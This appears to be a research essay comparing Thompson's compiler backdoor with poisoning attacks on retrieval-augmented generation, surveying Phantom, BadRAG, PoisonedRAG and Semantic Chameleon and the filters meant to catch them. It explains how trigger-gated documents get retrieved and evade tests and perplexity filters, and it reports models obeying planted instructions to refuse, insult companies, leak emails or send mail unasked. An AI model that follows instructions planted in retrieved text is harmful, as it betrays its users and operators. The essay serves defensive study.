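A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate its output bit for bit (Levsen, 2026, *reproduce.debian.net*). Levsen reports that in May 2026, independent rebuilding succeeded for 97.2% of the packages for standard 64-bit PCs in the next release of Debian, a major Linux distribution. The rest came from 512 source packages.

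That month Debian also began to enforce reproducibility. In *bits from the release team*, Gevers (2026) announced that "Debian must ship reproducible packages" and that Debian's software would now keep new packages out of the next release if nobody could reproduce them. The same applies to packages that used to be reproducible and no longer are. Gevers added in a follow-up that there would be exceptions, and Debian does not yet remove older packages that aren't reproducible. In June, Reproducible Builds (2026), which coordinates much of this work, reported that Debian's installer package had become reproducible for the first time.

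Progress elsewhere is patchier. The Reproducible Builds project's February 2026 report summarises a study by Oreofe Solarin of 2,000 public code repositories with instructions for building a Docker image, a common way to package an application. Only 56% produced an image. Of those, 2.7% were reproducible without changes, and 78.7% were still unreproducible after Solarin changed the build settings.

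Reproducibility alone does not stop Thompson's attack. Debian's rebuilding service recreates the original build environment, including the compiler, from a record of it. If that compiler were backdoored, the rebuild would reproduce the backdoor and the rebuilt file would match the original. Rebuilding catches someone who swaps a binary after a clean build, but detecting a backdoored compiler requires a second, independent compiler.

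The bootstrappable builds movement is shrinking the set of binaries that people have to accept without source, including the earlier compilers used to build today's. GNU Guix, another Linux distribution, used to start from about 250 MB of these binaries, which its manual calls "next to impossible" to audit. GNU Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* announced in 2023 that more than 22,000 packages now traced back to a program of 357 bytes. That program turns pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes. It is used to build a slightly more capable tool, which builds another, and so on up to a working C compiler.

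The starting program for x86 computers had shrunk to 181 bytes by October 2025, according to Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *GNU Mes' Full Source Bootstrap fixes "Trusting Trust"*. A person can check a program that small by hand. But in 2023 Guix still needed a separate 25 MB binary to run the process, which also requires an operating system. Nieuwenhuizen, who leads some of this work, does not claim that it has completely fixed the problem. Related projects are trying to replace the operating system with a minimal one.

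### Why the test does not carry over to answers

Thompson's backdoor is hidden from people who read the source code, but a defender with an independent compiler can find it. His result therefore doesn't support the general claim that well-made tampering is undetectable. It supports the narrower claim that reading source code can miss tampering in the compiler binary.

An exact comparison, as in diverse double-compiling, would be useless for checking a RAG system's answer against a second language model's. Given the same question and passages, the two models can state the same rule in different words. One might write "You have 30 days from your return" and the other "Claims are due within 30 days of returning".

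Exact comparison works for compilers because *s* determines what the output should be. Two untampered builds of the same deterministic compiler must be identical, so even one differing byte needs an explanation. Two language models are not builds of one program, and a question with its passages usually allows many acceptable answers. Removing randomness, so that one model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, would only be equivalent to the preliminary check, which a tampered compiler can pass.

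A looser comparison could be based on whether two answers mean the same thing. Wheeler considers a similar approach for compilers whose outputs differ harmlessly, for instance in a timestamp, but warns that it can be extremely difficult to show that the differences are harmless when an adversary may have produced them. The amount of text that differs is a poor guide to harm, since changing "30 days" to "90 days" alters one character but gives an employee the wrong deadline.

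Even a perfect comparison of meaning would test only the generator. Double-compiling checks whether a tool has added something to its input, and it leaves malicious source code for a human reviewer to find. A poisoned document is part of the input, so if both models receive the passage with the false 90-day limit, both may repeat it and give matching answers. A second tool is more useful earlier in the chain, where it can re-extract the text from the original file and check whether the stored version matches.

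## Phantom: a document retrieved only when a trigger word appears

In 2024 Chaudhari and colleagues described Phantom, an attack in which someone adds a single document to a knowledge base. The retriever returns the document only when a question contains a particular trigger word or name, such as "Xbox". The document contains instructions for the generator to misbehave, for instance by refusing to answer. The attacker doesn't alter the retriever, the generator or anyone else's documents.

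Phantom was the first full account of a document retrieved only when a trigger appears, but another triggered attack on RAG, *TrojanRAG* (2024), came slightly earlier. According to Tran and colleagues, TrojanRAG trains a compromised retriever to return the attacker's text when the trigger appears. They also describe an attack that trains the generator to misbehave when a retrieved passage contains the trigger. Both attacks tamper with a tool, as Thompson did with the compiler, so someone who read only the documents would miss part of the tampering. Phantom tampers only with the documents, so it is a better test of what a content audit can find.

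### The retrieval condition

Let *d* be the poisoned document, and let *s*ₖ(*q*) be the score of the *k*-th best of all the other passages for the question *q*, where *k* is the number of passages the retriever returns. The document is trigger-gated if two inequalities hold:

score(*q*, *d*) > *s*ₖ(*q*) when *q* contains the trigger

score(*q*, *d*) < *s*ₖ(*q*) when *q* does not contain the trigger

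The first inequality puts the document in the prompt, and the second keeps it out the rest of the time. The score the document has to exceed varies by question, because it depends on how closely the other passages match the question. Here are some invented scores for a document with the trigger "Xbox", in a system with *k* = 5.

| Question | Score of the poisoned document | Fifth-best score among the others | Retrieved? |
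|---|---|---|---|
| How much storage does an Xbox have? | 0.74 | 0.69 | Yes |
| How much storage does a PlayStation have? | 0.58 | 0.70 | No |
| Who repaired the office lift in 1987? | 0.36 | 0.33 | Yes |

The last question doesn't contain the trigger, but the knowledge base has almost nothing about lifts, so a score of 0.36 is enough for the document to be retrieved. The second inequality fails, which the attacker didn't want.

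Any document in a knowledge base is retrieved only for some questions. The passage with the false 90-day limit enters the prompt only when somebody asks about something like travel claims, but anyone who tests the system on its expenses policy will probably ask such a question. Phantom's document is retrieved when a question contains one particular word or name, whatever else the question is about, so the trigger need not relate to the subjects a tester thinks of checking.

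A word can serve as a trigger only if adding it to a question moves the question's embedding far enough that some passage can be close to questions containing the word and further from those without it. Phantom tested 198 words from real search queries and counted a word as viable if the attack succeeded with it more than once. About half the words were viable.

Repeating the trigger in a passage is not enough either. The researchers wrote such passages for three triggers, and none reached the top five. The retriever compares overall meaning, so a passage full of the word "Xbox" is still a poor match for a question about Xbox storage.

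### Results of the original tests

The main experiments used MS MARCO, a standard collection of more than 8 million passages with about a million real user queries. The retriever, an openly available model called Contriever, returned five passages per question. The triggers were common brand and celebrity names, because people often ask about brands and celebrities and a hostile answer could damage their reputations. For each trigger, the researchers chose 25 test queries in which the word occurred naturally. They ran everything three times, so each percentage below represents 75 trials.

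Depending on the trigger, the single poisoned document ranked in the top five of more than 8 million documents for 89.3% to 100% of the queries.

The effect on the answers is harder to judge. One attack was meant to make the system refuse to answer, and some models often did that anyway. For each model in this table, the first figure is the refusal rate without the attack and the second is the rate with it.

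| | Trigger "iPhone" | Trigger "Netflix" | Trigger "Spotify" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 52.0% → 93.3% | 50.7% → 86.7% | 50.7% → 92.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 13.3% → 88.0% | 33.3% → 97.3% | 16.0% → 100.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 49.3% → 80.0% | 57.3% → 85.3% | 57.3% → 66.7% |
| Llama3-8B | 6.7% → 74.6% | 12.0% → 93.3% | 18.6% → 81.3% |
| Retrieval failures | 9.3% | 2.7% | 0.0% |

With Llama3-8B, nearly all the refusals are due to the document. With Gemma-7B and the trigger "Spotify", the reported success rate is 66.7%, but the document produced only about seven extra refusals in 75 trials, even though the retriever returned it every time. For Gemma-2B and "iPhone", the table's figures work out to 70 refusals but only 68 retrievals, so at least two of the refusals counted as successes happened without the document.

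The biased-opinion attack, which tried to make the model say something hostile about the company or person named in the question, gives clearer evidence. None of the four models made such a statement without the attack, and with it they did so on 80.0% to 96.0% of queries. For the trigger "LeBron James", retrieval failed on 4.0% of queries and Llama3-8B made a hostile statement on 96.0%, so it presumably did so whenever it received the poisoned document.

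When this kind of attack succeeded, the answer was sometimes still useful. Llama3-8B tended to output a statement of hatred for the company and then answer the question properly, while Gemma-7B more often gave only the hostile statement. A user could hardly miss the hostility in either case.

More harmful instructions worked less often. Vicuna-7B insulted the user on 52.0% of queries, and Llama3-8B produced a threat on 28.0%. In another test, the document got Llama3-8B to use an email tool on 64.0% of queries, although the user had not asked it to send anything. Retrieval failed on at most 2.7% of queries in these tests, so the attack failed mostly because the generator did not follow the document's instructions.

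The low rate of retrieval failure depends heavily on the retriever. With DPR, retrieval failed on 29.3% to 62% of queries, and with a version of Contriever trained further on MS MARCO, it failed on 6.7% to 48%. An attacker who guesses the wrong retriever is even less likely to succeed. Passages made for the original Contriever reached the top five only 16% of the time with the further-trained version, and never with DPR or ANCE. But an attacker may not need to know what else is in the knowledge base, since a passage prepared using MS MARCO always reached the top five when the researchers moved it to a different collection.

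Retrieval also depended on *k*, the number of passages returned. For the trigger "Xbox", retrieval failures fell from 16.0% to 10.7% to 6.7% as *k* rose from 3 to 5 to 10. The inequalities predict this, since the tenth-best passage is easier to beat than the third-best. But the success rate for producing a biased opinion with Gemma-2B rose from 66.7% to 88.0% and then fell to 70.7%, so getting the document into the prompt more often did not always change more answers.

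Phantom also tests the refusal attack on two larger commercial models without access to their internals. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 50.7% to 68.0% of queries, and GPT-4 refused 10.7% to 25.3%. The paper gives no refusal rates without the attack for either model. Some of the smaller models refused often enough without the attack that the lower GPT-4 figures are weak evidence that it worked. All the models in the study are now more than two years old.

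### Chat with RTX

The most realistic test used NVIDIA's Chat with RTX, an application that lets people run RAG on their own computers. NVIDIA had not disclosed which retriever it used, so the researchers prepared their documents using the retriever Contriever and hoped they would also work in Chat with RTX.

Phantom first tested the attack by adding one file to the collection of gaming articles that came with the application. When a question contained "Xbox", the retriever ranked the file first and the model began its answer with a hostile statement. The second test used about 50,000 emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company, with the ordinary word "credit" as the trigger. A question containing "credit" made the model print everything it had retrieved, including other people's emails. A similar question about finance tips, without the word, did not retrieve the poisoned file.

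The researchers reported the attack to NVIDIA. They give a few example conversations, which show that the attack can work on a real product whose retriever the attacker doesn't know, but they don't give a success rate.

### Questions without the trigger

The finance question is the only direct check of the second inequality in Phantom's evaluation. The study's measure of retrieval failure covers only queries that contain the trigger, so it doesn't show how often the document is retrieved for queries without it.

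Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) measured both in *BadRAG*. Their attack, published soon after Phantom, is similar but uses ten poisoned passages and a group of related triggers, such as names and phrases associated with the US Republican Party. Their results on MS MARCO, below, show the share of queries for which at least one poisoned passage reached the top ten.

| Retriever | With a trigger | Without a trigger |
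|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| DPR | 35.7% | 0.29% |
| ANCE | 29.6% | 0.09% |

Contriever reliably retrieves the poisoned passages when the trigger appears and rarely does otherwise. The other two retrievers also rarely retrieve them without the trigger, though slightly more often than Contriever, and they often fail to retrieve them with it. When Contriever was set to return 50 passages, the rate at which it retrieved poisoned passages without the trigger rose about elevenfold, to 1.34%.

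These figures probably don't transfer exactly to Phantom. Xue and colleagues describe ten passages as 0.04% of the collection, which implies a collection of about 25,000. In a collection of 8 million, a poisoned passage competes with far more passages, so it should be harder to retrieve with or without the trigger.

### Attempts to reproduce the attack

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) later tested Phantom on five standard datasets in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, and its attack success rate was zero on all of them. They report that BadRAG also fell well short of its original results, even though they had reproduced both attacks faithfully.

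The attack failed at retrieval. The benchmark also gave Phantom a retrieval score of zero, so the poisoned documents never reached the top five and the generator had no chance to obey them. One plausible explanation is the similarity measure. Zhang and colleagues used Contriever, as the original study did, but with cosine similarity, which depends only on an embedding's direction. Phantom defines its retrieval condition with a dot product, which also increases with the embedding's length. A passage that scored highly partly because its embedding was long would lose that advantage under cosine similarity. If this is the reason, the operator's choice of similarity measure could determine whether the attack works.

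Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, had more success. They used DPR with dot-product scoring, retrieved ten passages per query, and added five poisoned documents with the trigger "iPhone". They appended the trigger to 200 ordinary queries from each of three datasets and tried to make Llama2-7B refuse to answer.

| Dataset | Attack success rate | Accuracy without the attack | Accuracy with it |
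|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 24.0% | 52.0% | 48.0% |
| HotpotQA | 60.0% | 37.5% | 13.5% |
| MS MARCO | 38.5% | 40.5% | 26.0% |

On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded on nearly a quarter of the queries but lowered accuracy by only four points. The system would presumably have got many of the affected questions wrong anyway.

These studies show that trigger-gated documents are possible and can work very well under favourable conditions, but that the original figures are a poor guide to how often an attack would work on another system. There is also little evidence about defences. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) lists 21 published evaluations of defences against RAG poisoning, and names Phantom among the attacks for only one, the study by Kim and colleagues. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, which is on the same list, also includes Phantom.

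### Hidden from tests, open to readers

Kumar and Sahaym write that attacks such as Phantom hide "the payload behind triggers". The payload is hidden from someone who tests the system with questions that don't contain the trigger. Thompson's login backdoor escaped ordinary testing in the same way.

The trigger does not hide a poisoned document from an auditor who reads the stored files. It controls only whether a passage reaches the generator. The document has to contain the payload in words, because the generator gets the attacker's instructions from that text. An auditor who opened one of Phantom's documents would find an instruction telling a language model to refuse questions or insult a company, which would look very strange in a collection of encyclopedia articles or expenses rules.

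An auditor can see that something is wrong with the document, and delete it, without knowing the trigger. They may not be able to work out the trigger by reading, because an instruction to refuse every question need not mention the word that sets it off. Retrieval depends on how the passage's embedding compares with the question's, so somebody would have to run the retriever on different questions to find out which ones bring the document up.

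Thompson's attack also needed a tampered compiler that could copy its tampering into each rebuild. Phantom's document doesn't need to copy itself, because it stays in the knowledge base until somebody removes it. It also works without tampering with the retriever or the generator. The retriever returns the highest-scoring passages, as it should, and the generator reads them, though following instructions in a retrieved passage is arguably a flaw in the generator.

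Phantom therefore does not support the idea that a poisoned document must be absent from the text an audit inspects. If its document survives an audit, the auditor either did not read it or did not recognise it as poisoned.

An auditor who reads only a sample of a collection of 8 million passages will almost certainly miss the poisoned document. Software can examine every passage. Kim and colleagues tried a filter that looks for improbable text, and it removed every Phantom document that the retriever had returned.

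An attacker can make the document harder to recognise, but the attack then seems to succeed less often. Kim and colleagues also tested a related attack that produces more fluent text, with the same trigger and the same instruction to refuse. It succeeded on 9.5% to 20.5% of queries, compared with 24.0% to 60.0% for Phantom. The more natural wording would make the passage look less odd, but anyone who read it could still see the instruction.

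One of the attacks by Xue and colleagues is harder for a reader to detect because it contains no instruction to the model. It uses real, one-sided news articles to make answers about a subject more negative. For questions about Donald Trump, the share of negative answers from GPT-4 rose from 0.22% to 72.0%. An auditor checking each statement might find nothing false. The passages also include text meant only to attract the retriever, which the researchers call meaningless and a careful reader could notice. But even an auditor who overlooked it would have seen all of the harmful text and failed to recognize it as harmful.

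### How often the trigger comes up

How well a trigger hides a document from query tests depends on how rare it is. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 questions contains it, and that the gate works perfectly. A tester puts 1,000 questions to the system, chosen at random from the kind that users ask. The chance that none of them contains the trigger is

(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

so the test misses the document about 90% of the time. Over the next million questions from real users, the retriever can be expected to return it about 100 times.

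| Questions with the trigger | Chance that 1,000 random tests miss it | Tests needed for a 95% chance of including it | Expected retrievals in a million live questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | About 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | About 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | About 300,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | About 3 million | 1 |

A rarer trigger is harder to find but affects fewer users. If testers draw *n* questions from the same mix as *N* live ones, the expected number of retrievals in the test is *n*/*N* times the number in live use, whatever trigger the attacker chooses. In the example, 100 live retrievals correspond to 0.1 in the test. An attacker who wants to affect ten times as many users has to accept ten times as many expected retrievals in the test.

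A low count may still be enough for some attackers. A hostile remark about a games console matters little unless many people see it, but one leaked set of emails or one wrong answer about a drug dose could do serious harm. An attacker targeting one person might prefer a trigger that only that person is likely to type.

The calculation also assumes that the poisoned document is never retrieved without its trigger, but in practice this can happen. In the experiment by Xue and colleagues with Contriever on MS MARCO, a poisoned passage reached the top ten for 0.12% of queries without a trigger, which is twelve times the frequency of the trigger in the example. At that rate, 1,000 random questions would have about a 70% chance of retrieving a poisoned passage by accident. The rate is for ten poisoned passages together, so a single document would probably be retrieved by accident less often. A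 tester who looked only at the answers might also miss an accidental retrieval if the passage didn't affect the answer, but it would appear in the retrieval log.

Testers can also target likely triggers instead of choosing questions at random. Phantom's triggers were mostly famous brands and people, so a tester could ask one question about each of several thousand such names. Testers could even ask a question for every word in a 50,000-word vocabulary and check only what the retriever returns, without generating answers. This becomes impractical if the trigger is a phrase, because 50,000 words form 2.5 billion ordered pairs.

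The trigger can also expose the document once a real user's question has retrieved it. Xue and colleagues suggest masking each word of the question in turn and scoring the retrieved passages again. An ordinary passage matches the question as a whole, so masking one word should change its score only modestly, but the score of a trigger-gated passage drops sharply when the trigger is masked. This worked well in their tests when the trigger was a single token. For two-token triggers they had to mask two tokens at a time, and a defender doesn't know the trigger's length in advance. Masking more tokens than necessary also made ordinary questions look suspicious.

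## Audits of stored documents: PoisonedRAG and Semantic Chameleon

The main weakness of query tests is that they can miss a poisoned document that is retrieved only when a query contains a trigger. An auditor who reads all the stored documents will see it anyway, but must still recognize that the text is bad, which depends on what the attacker wrote. Most research on this question concerns poisoned documents that have no special trigger and are retrieved whenever someone asks about their subject.

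### Five false texts per question

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) described the best-known attack of this kind. The attacker chooses a question and a wrong answer, then adds several texts that support the wrong answer. In the paper's example, the question is who runs OpenAI and the attacker's answer is Tim Cook. The retriever must return each text for the question, and a model that reads the text must give the wrong answer.

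In the main experiments, the researchers added five texts for each target question. The results below are for an attacker who could not see the knowledge base, use the retriever or query the language model.

| Source of the questions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 99% |
| MS MARCO | 91% |

The knowledge base for Natural Questions held 2,681,468 clean texts. In a larger test with 21 million Wikipedia passages, the same kind of attacker succeeded on 94% to 100% of questions, depending on the question dataset.

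The attack works largely because the poisoned passages outnumber the accurate ones. The retriever returned five passages per question, and on Natural Questions about 96% of them were the attacker's, so the model rarely received anything that contradicted them. When Bin Munir and colleagues had the retriever return 50 passages, the undefended system gave the attacker's answer to only 64% of MS MARCO questions. Zou and colleagues tested models from 2023 or earlier, so the exact rates are now mostly of historical interest.

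Unlike Phantom's document, these texts are easy to expose with a query test. Anyone who asks the system who runs OpenAI will see the wrong name. But a tester has to think of asking that question, and an attacker can choose any question.

### Filtering improbable and repeated text

Zou and colleagues tried two automatic checks that can run on stored text without waiting for a question. The first uses perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model finds a text. For a text of *n* words, where *P*(*w*ᵢ) is the probability the model gives to word *i* after reading the words before it,

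perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *P*(*w*ᵢ))

If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 30, the perplexity is 30. Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, measured an average perplexity of 28.4 for ordinary passages from Natural Questions, and 95% of them were below 48.6. Strings made by an early attack that optimised only for retrieval averaged 847. A filter with a threshold of 50 would catch most strings like these but also flag nearly 5% of the ordinary passages.

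Zou and colleagues found that the perplexity scores of their clean and poisoned texts overlapped heavily. A threshold low enough to catch most of the poisoned texts also flagged a large share of the clean ones. They suggest this is because GPT-4, which writes well, wrote most of the poisoned text. Bin Munir and colleagues go further, noting that text from a language model is often more fluent than real web pages.

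The paper is vague about how it computed these scores. The only software it names for the purpose is a tokeniser, which splits text into tokens but cannot estimate their probabilities. It therefore helps that Kumar and Sahaym repeated the test with GPT-2, an old and small language model, and set the threshold to flag about 1% of clean passages.

| Collection | Poisoned passages missed | Clean passages flagged |
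|---|---|---|
| General (Natural Questions) | 100% | 0.5% |
| Medical | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| Financial | 100% | 0.5% |
| Legal | 55.1% | 0.0% |

Only the first row uses the text that Zou and colleagues released. Kumar and Sahaym generated the other poisoned passages from a template, and they warn that the results depend on both the collection and the writer of the poisoned text. A perplexity filter that does very well on medical abstracts may be useless on financial reports. Kumar and Sahaym tested only passages that the retriever had returned, but a passage's perplexity does not depend on the question, so an audit of the store would give each passage the same score.

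In the general collection, a random poisoned passage had higher perplexity than a random clean one about 77% of the time. But the two groups' scores overlapped too much for a threshold to separate them. Even when Kumar and Sahaym allowed the filter to flag 5% of clean passages, it missed 81% of the poisoned ones.

In the second check, Zou and colleagues hashed every text and deleted duplicates with matching hashes, which left the attack success rate unchanged on all three datasets. The five texts for a question make the same false claim, but GPT-4 wrote each one separately, so their hashes differ. Kumar and Sahaym tried a check that also removes near-duplicates with very similar embeddings, but it still missed between 34% and 79% of the poisoned passages, depending on the collection.

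### Three kinds of poisoned text

These results vary so much partly because researchers use "poisoned document" for texts that look very different.

| Kind of text | What a reader sees | What an auditor needs to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled string | Words that make no sense together | The ability to read the language |
| Plain instruction | A command addressed to a language model | Some idea of what belongs in the collection |
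| Fluent false statement | An ordinary sentence | The correct fact |

Garbled strings can attract the retriever, but Zou and colleagues say they cannot by themselves make a model give a chosen answer. Instructions can, but Zou and colleagues cite earlier studies that detected injected instructions with few misses and few false alarms. A document can also combine these kinds of text, such as a garbled passage next to a clear instruction, but then the most obvious part may expose the rest.

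Fluent false statements are different because nothing is wrong with the writing. Passage B, with its 90-day limit for travel claims, is as well written as passage A. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) and *One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) both report attacks that need only one fluent document and that existing defences often miss.

Comparing documents with one another is of limited use in an audit. An auditor who finds both passages knows that at least one is wrong or out of date, but needs the company's real rule to know which. Kumar and Sahaym tested a filter that looks for contradictions among retrieved passages and keeps the largest group that agrees. In the general collection, it missed 93.5% of the poisoned passages and removed 45.8% of the clean ones. One likely reason is that five poisoned passages making the same claim look like a consensus.

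Kumar and Sahaym also exclude from their study the question of whether a fluent statement from a legitimate source is true. That is reasonable for a study of filters, since perplexity and similarity scores measure how a text is written and what it resembles. But it means we can learn little about passage B, even from good results with such filters.

### What human readers notice

Published tests with human readers seem to be rare. In one, Qian had ten people with research experience in language processing rate 600 documents, 150 from each of four types, for fluency, coherence, apparent plausibility and suspiciousness. The study counted a document as flagged if its combined suspiciousness rating was at least 4 out of 5.

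| Type of document | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.3% |
| Garbled | 83.3% |
| Qian's version of PoisonedRAG | 56.7% |
| Fluent poison | 14.7% |

Readers caught most of the garbled documents. They flagged fluent poisoned documents about twice as often as ordinary ones, but with counts of only 22 and 11, the difference could be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.064).

The figure for PoisonedRAG probably does not apply to the original texts. Qian's version had an average perplexity of 413, far above that of ordinary passages, whereas Zou and colleagues found that the perplexity of their texts largely overlapped with that of clean text. Readers would presumably flag the originals less often.

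The study measured how odd a document looks. Qian asked the readers whether a passage seemed factual, not whether its claim was true, and did not ask them to check it against a reliable source. An accountant who knew the expenses policy would reject passage B at once, however natural it sounded. But the study may overstate how well human auditors detect poisoned documents, because three-quarters of its documents were poisoned, and someone who has read several thousand harmless documents in a row is likely to be less alert.

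### Semantic Chameleon: the same filters on two collections

In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) tested whether poison is harder to find in some collections than in others. One collection had 67,941 questions and answers from Security Stack Exchange, a computer security forum, and the other had 96,561 Wikipedia articles. Thornton used the same embedding model for both.

The attack used pairs of documents meant to make an assistant give dangerous technical advice, such as how to get around a login check. One document in each pair was mostly legitimate and connected ordinary topics to the other, which contained the harmful advice. Thornton gave both documents to five language models in 15 scenarios, and the attack succeeded in 46.7% of them with GPT-5.3 and 93.3% with Llama 4. No model produced harmful output when it received only the mostly legitimate document, so the payload was in the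 other document, in words that an auditor could read.

Thornton evaluated four ways of finding the poisoned documents. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged documents that really are poisoned) with recall (the share of poisoned documents that the method flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 1.

| Method | What it examines | F1 on Wikipedia | F1 on the security forum |
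|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword anomaly | How rare a document's words are in the collection | 0.400 | 0.010 |
| Semantic drift | How far its embedding is from the collection's average | 0.182 | 0.014 |
| Query pattern differential | Whether the retriever returns it mainly for sensitive questions | 0.632 | 0.171 |
| Clustering | Which documents the retriever keeps returning together | 0.182 | 0.003 |

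Only keyword anomaly and semantic drift can run on stored text alone, and both nearly failed on the security forum. Thornton attributes this to words such as "bypass" and "injection", which stand out in an encyclopedia but are common in a security forum. An attack on a specialist collection naturally uses that field's vocabulary, so a filter that looks for unusual words will find few.

Query pattern differential did best on both collections because it measures how the retriever treats a document. But it needs a record of past or test questions, and someone has to decide in advance which questions count as sensitive.

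Thornton also reports how many false alarms two of the methods would produce at fixed settings.

| Method | Collection | False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Poisoned documents found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query pattern differential | Security forum | 0.01% | 6.8 | 16.7% |
| Query pattern differential | Wikipedia | 0.01% | 9.7 | 66.7% |
| Keyword anomaly | Security forum | 0.1% | 68 | 66.7% |
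| Keyword anomaly | Wikipedia | 0.1% | 97 | 100% |

The false-positive rate is the share of clean documents that a method flags. The daily figures are this rate multiplied by the size of the collection, assuming one full scan per day. At 0.1%, for example, a scan of 67,941 documents produces about 68 false alarms.

The two tables are hard to reconcile for the keyword method on the security forum. If the method found two-thirds of the poisoned documents, there were at least three. Finding two of three with 68 false alarms gives an F1 score of about 0.055, more than five times the 0.010 that Thornton lists as the method's best. The figures may come from different tests. Thornton calls the detection results exploratory, and they rest on only a few attacks, so the gap between the two collections is more believable than any single score.

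### Poison that nobody retrieves

Thornton also tried the attack on 156,777 technical documents from a large network security company, in three scenarios: getting around a VPN, a firewall and software that protects individual computers. In all three, the retriever did not return poisoned documents prepared for other collections, but it ranked those prepared with the company's own embedding model first or second.

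Three scenarios are too few for a reliable rate, and Thornton tested none of the detection methods on this collection. The generic documents may have failed because of the company's distinctive vocabulary, the change of embedding model or both. Still, the contrast illustrates that an auditor cannot tell whether a poisoned document endangers a particular system just by reading it, because the danger depends on the retriever and the other documents.

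This can lead to mistakes in either direction. The generic documents would have passed a query test on the company's system, although they would still have been in the store and might have become active if the embedding model changed. A content audit could have found them, but it might have flagged documents that no user would ever receive.

An operator can also reduce the danger without finding the poisoned documents. In 50 attacks on the security forum, the retriever returned both documents of a pair 38% of the time when it used embeddings alone. When Thornton combined embeddings with keyword search, the rate fell to zero. Attackers who prepared for the combined search succeeded in 20% to 44% of attempts without their documents appearing too often for harmless questions.

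### One bad document in 100,000

If one document in a knowledge base of 100,000 is poisoned, an auditor who reads a random sample of 1,000 has a 1% chance of reading it.

A filter can scan all 100,000 documents, but even with a low false-positive rate it will flag many clean ones. The table assumes the filter has a 90% chance of flagging the poisoned document.

| False-positive rate | Clean documents flagged | Chance that a given flagged document is the poisoned one |
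|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 1,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | About 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | About 10 | 8% |

At a rate of 1%, a reviewer has to read about 1,000 harmless documents to find one bad one, which takes 50 hours at three minutes each. Because nearly all the alarms are false, the reviewer will also be tempted to assume that the next one is false.

Even so, the filter is much better than random sampling. Reading the 1,000 documents it flags gives an auditor a 90% chance of opening the poisoned one, compared with 1% for 1,000 documents chosen at random. How much a filter helps depends on the poison. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the perplexity filter that Kumar and Sahaym tested caught 19% of the original PoisonedRAG passages. If it did equally well on this store, an auditor who read the roughly 5,000 flagged documents would have a 19% chance of opening the poisoned one, compared with 5% for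 a random sample of that size.

If a filter flags a fluent false statement, a reader who opens the document but doesn't know the correct fact will probably mark it as another false alarm. Readers also raise false alarms themselves. In Qian's study, they flagged 7.3% of ordinary documents, which would be about 7,300 in a store of this size.

These calculations need a false-positive rate, which published studies often omit. Of the 21 evaluations of defences that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, 12 do not report one for the setting at which the filter would run. A filter can catch every poisoned document by flagging nearly everything, so a high detection rate alone is little evidence that the filter is usable for an audit.

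### Checking documents before they enter the index

Most alarms in a daily scan would be repeats, since a clean document flagged on Monday would be flagged again on Tuesday. An operator could instead check each document only when someone adds or changes it. If 500 new documents arrive in a day, a filter with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about five, few enough for one person to read properly. This check is also the best time to ask who supplied a document and whether its claims are true.

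Few researchers seem to have studied filters that work before any question arrives. Kumar and Sahaym list only four kinds of defence at this stage: removing duplicates, looking for unusual embeddings, verifying where documents come from and estimating how reliable each source is. Detection of any kind "remains relatively underexplored", according to *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026).

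Many studies assume that the poisoned document is already in the store. *DenialRAG* (2026) tests its attack against five defences, all of which act after the document has been stored. Thornton's threat model also rules out blocking the document before it enters the store. Even the first filter in *TriShieldRAG* (2026), called the "Ingest Guard", runs between the retriever and the generator.

One technical reason for this preference is that a poisoned passage often matches its target question unusually closely, and a filter can measure that match only once it has a question. Another is that false alarms do less harm when a filter checks only retrieved passages. The filter from *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) flagged about 10% of clean passages when Kumar and Sahaym tested it. Losing one retrieved passage in ten may not affect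 an answer much, but deleting 10,000 documents from a store of 100,000 would do serious damage.

Kumar and Sahaym tested one of the filters meant to run in advance, which looks for unusual embeddings. It missed 70% to 85% of the PoisonedRAG passages across their four collections and flagged 3.5% to 15.4% of the clean ones. They used their own version of the filter and applied it to retrieved passages, so the results are only a rough guide to how it would perform on incoming documents.

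### Why these are not Thompson's failures

An auditor with unlimited time and every relevant fact, searching the knowledge base that Zou and colleagues poisoned, would eventually find the statement that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, recognize it as false, and delete it. The same auditor would not find Thompson's backdoor by reading the compiler's clean source code, because the backdoor is not in that code.

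PoisonedRAG is therefore strong evidence against the claim that audits cannot find a well-made poisoned document. Its texts succeeded on more than 90% of questions, which is the most natural measure of how well made they were, yet anyone who knew the right answer could have recognised them. Thornton's harmful documents were readable too. An audit would have missed either kind only if nobody opened the document, a filter gave it an unremarkable score, or the reader did not know enough to recognise it.

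Real auditors have limited time and knowledge, so when deciding how far to trust a passed audit, it makes little practical difference whether tampering was absent from the material they inspected or present but unrecognised. A defender of the comparison could fairly argue this. But these are familiar limits of inspection, and their seriousness does not depend on Thompson's backdoor.

A false document is also easier to remove than Thompson's backdoor. Once an operator deletes the document and its index entries, the harm is gone, and rebuilding the index from the remaining files will not bring it back. Thompson's backdoor returns if someone uses the tampered binary to rebuild the compiler, even from clean source.

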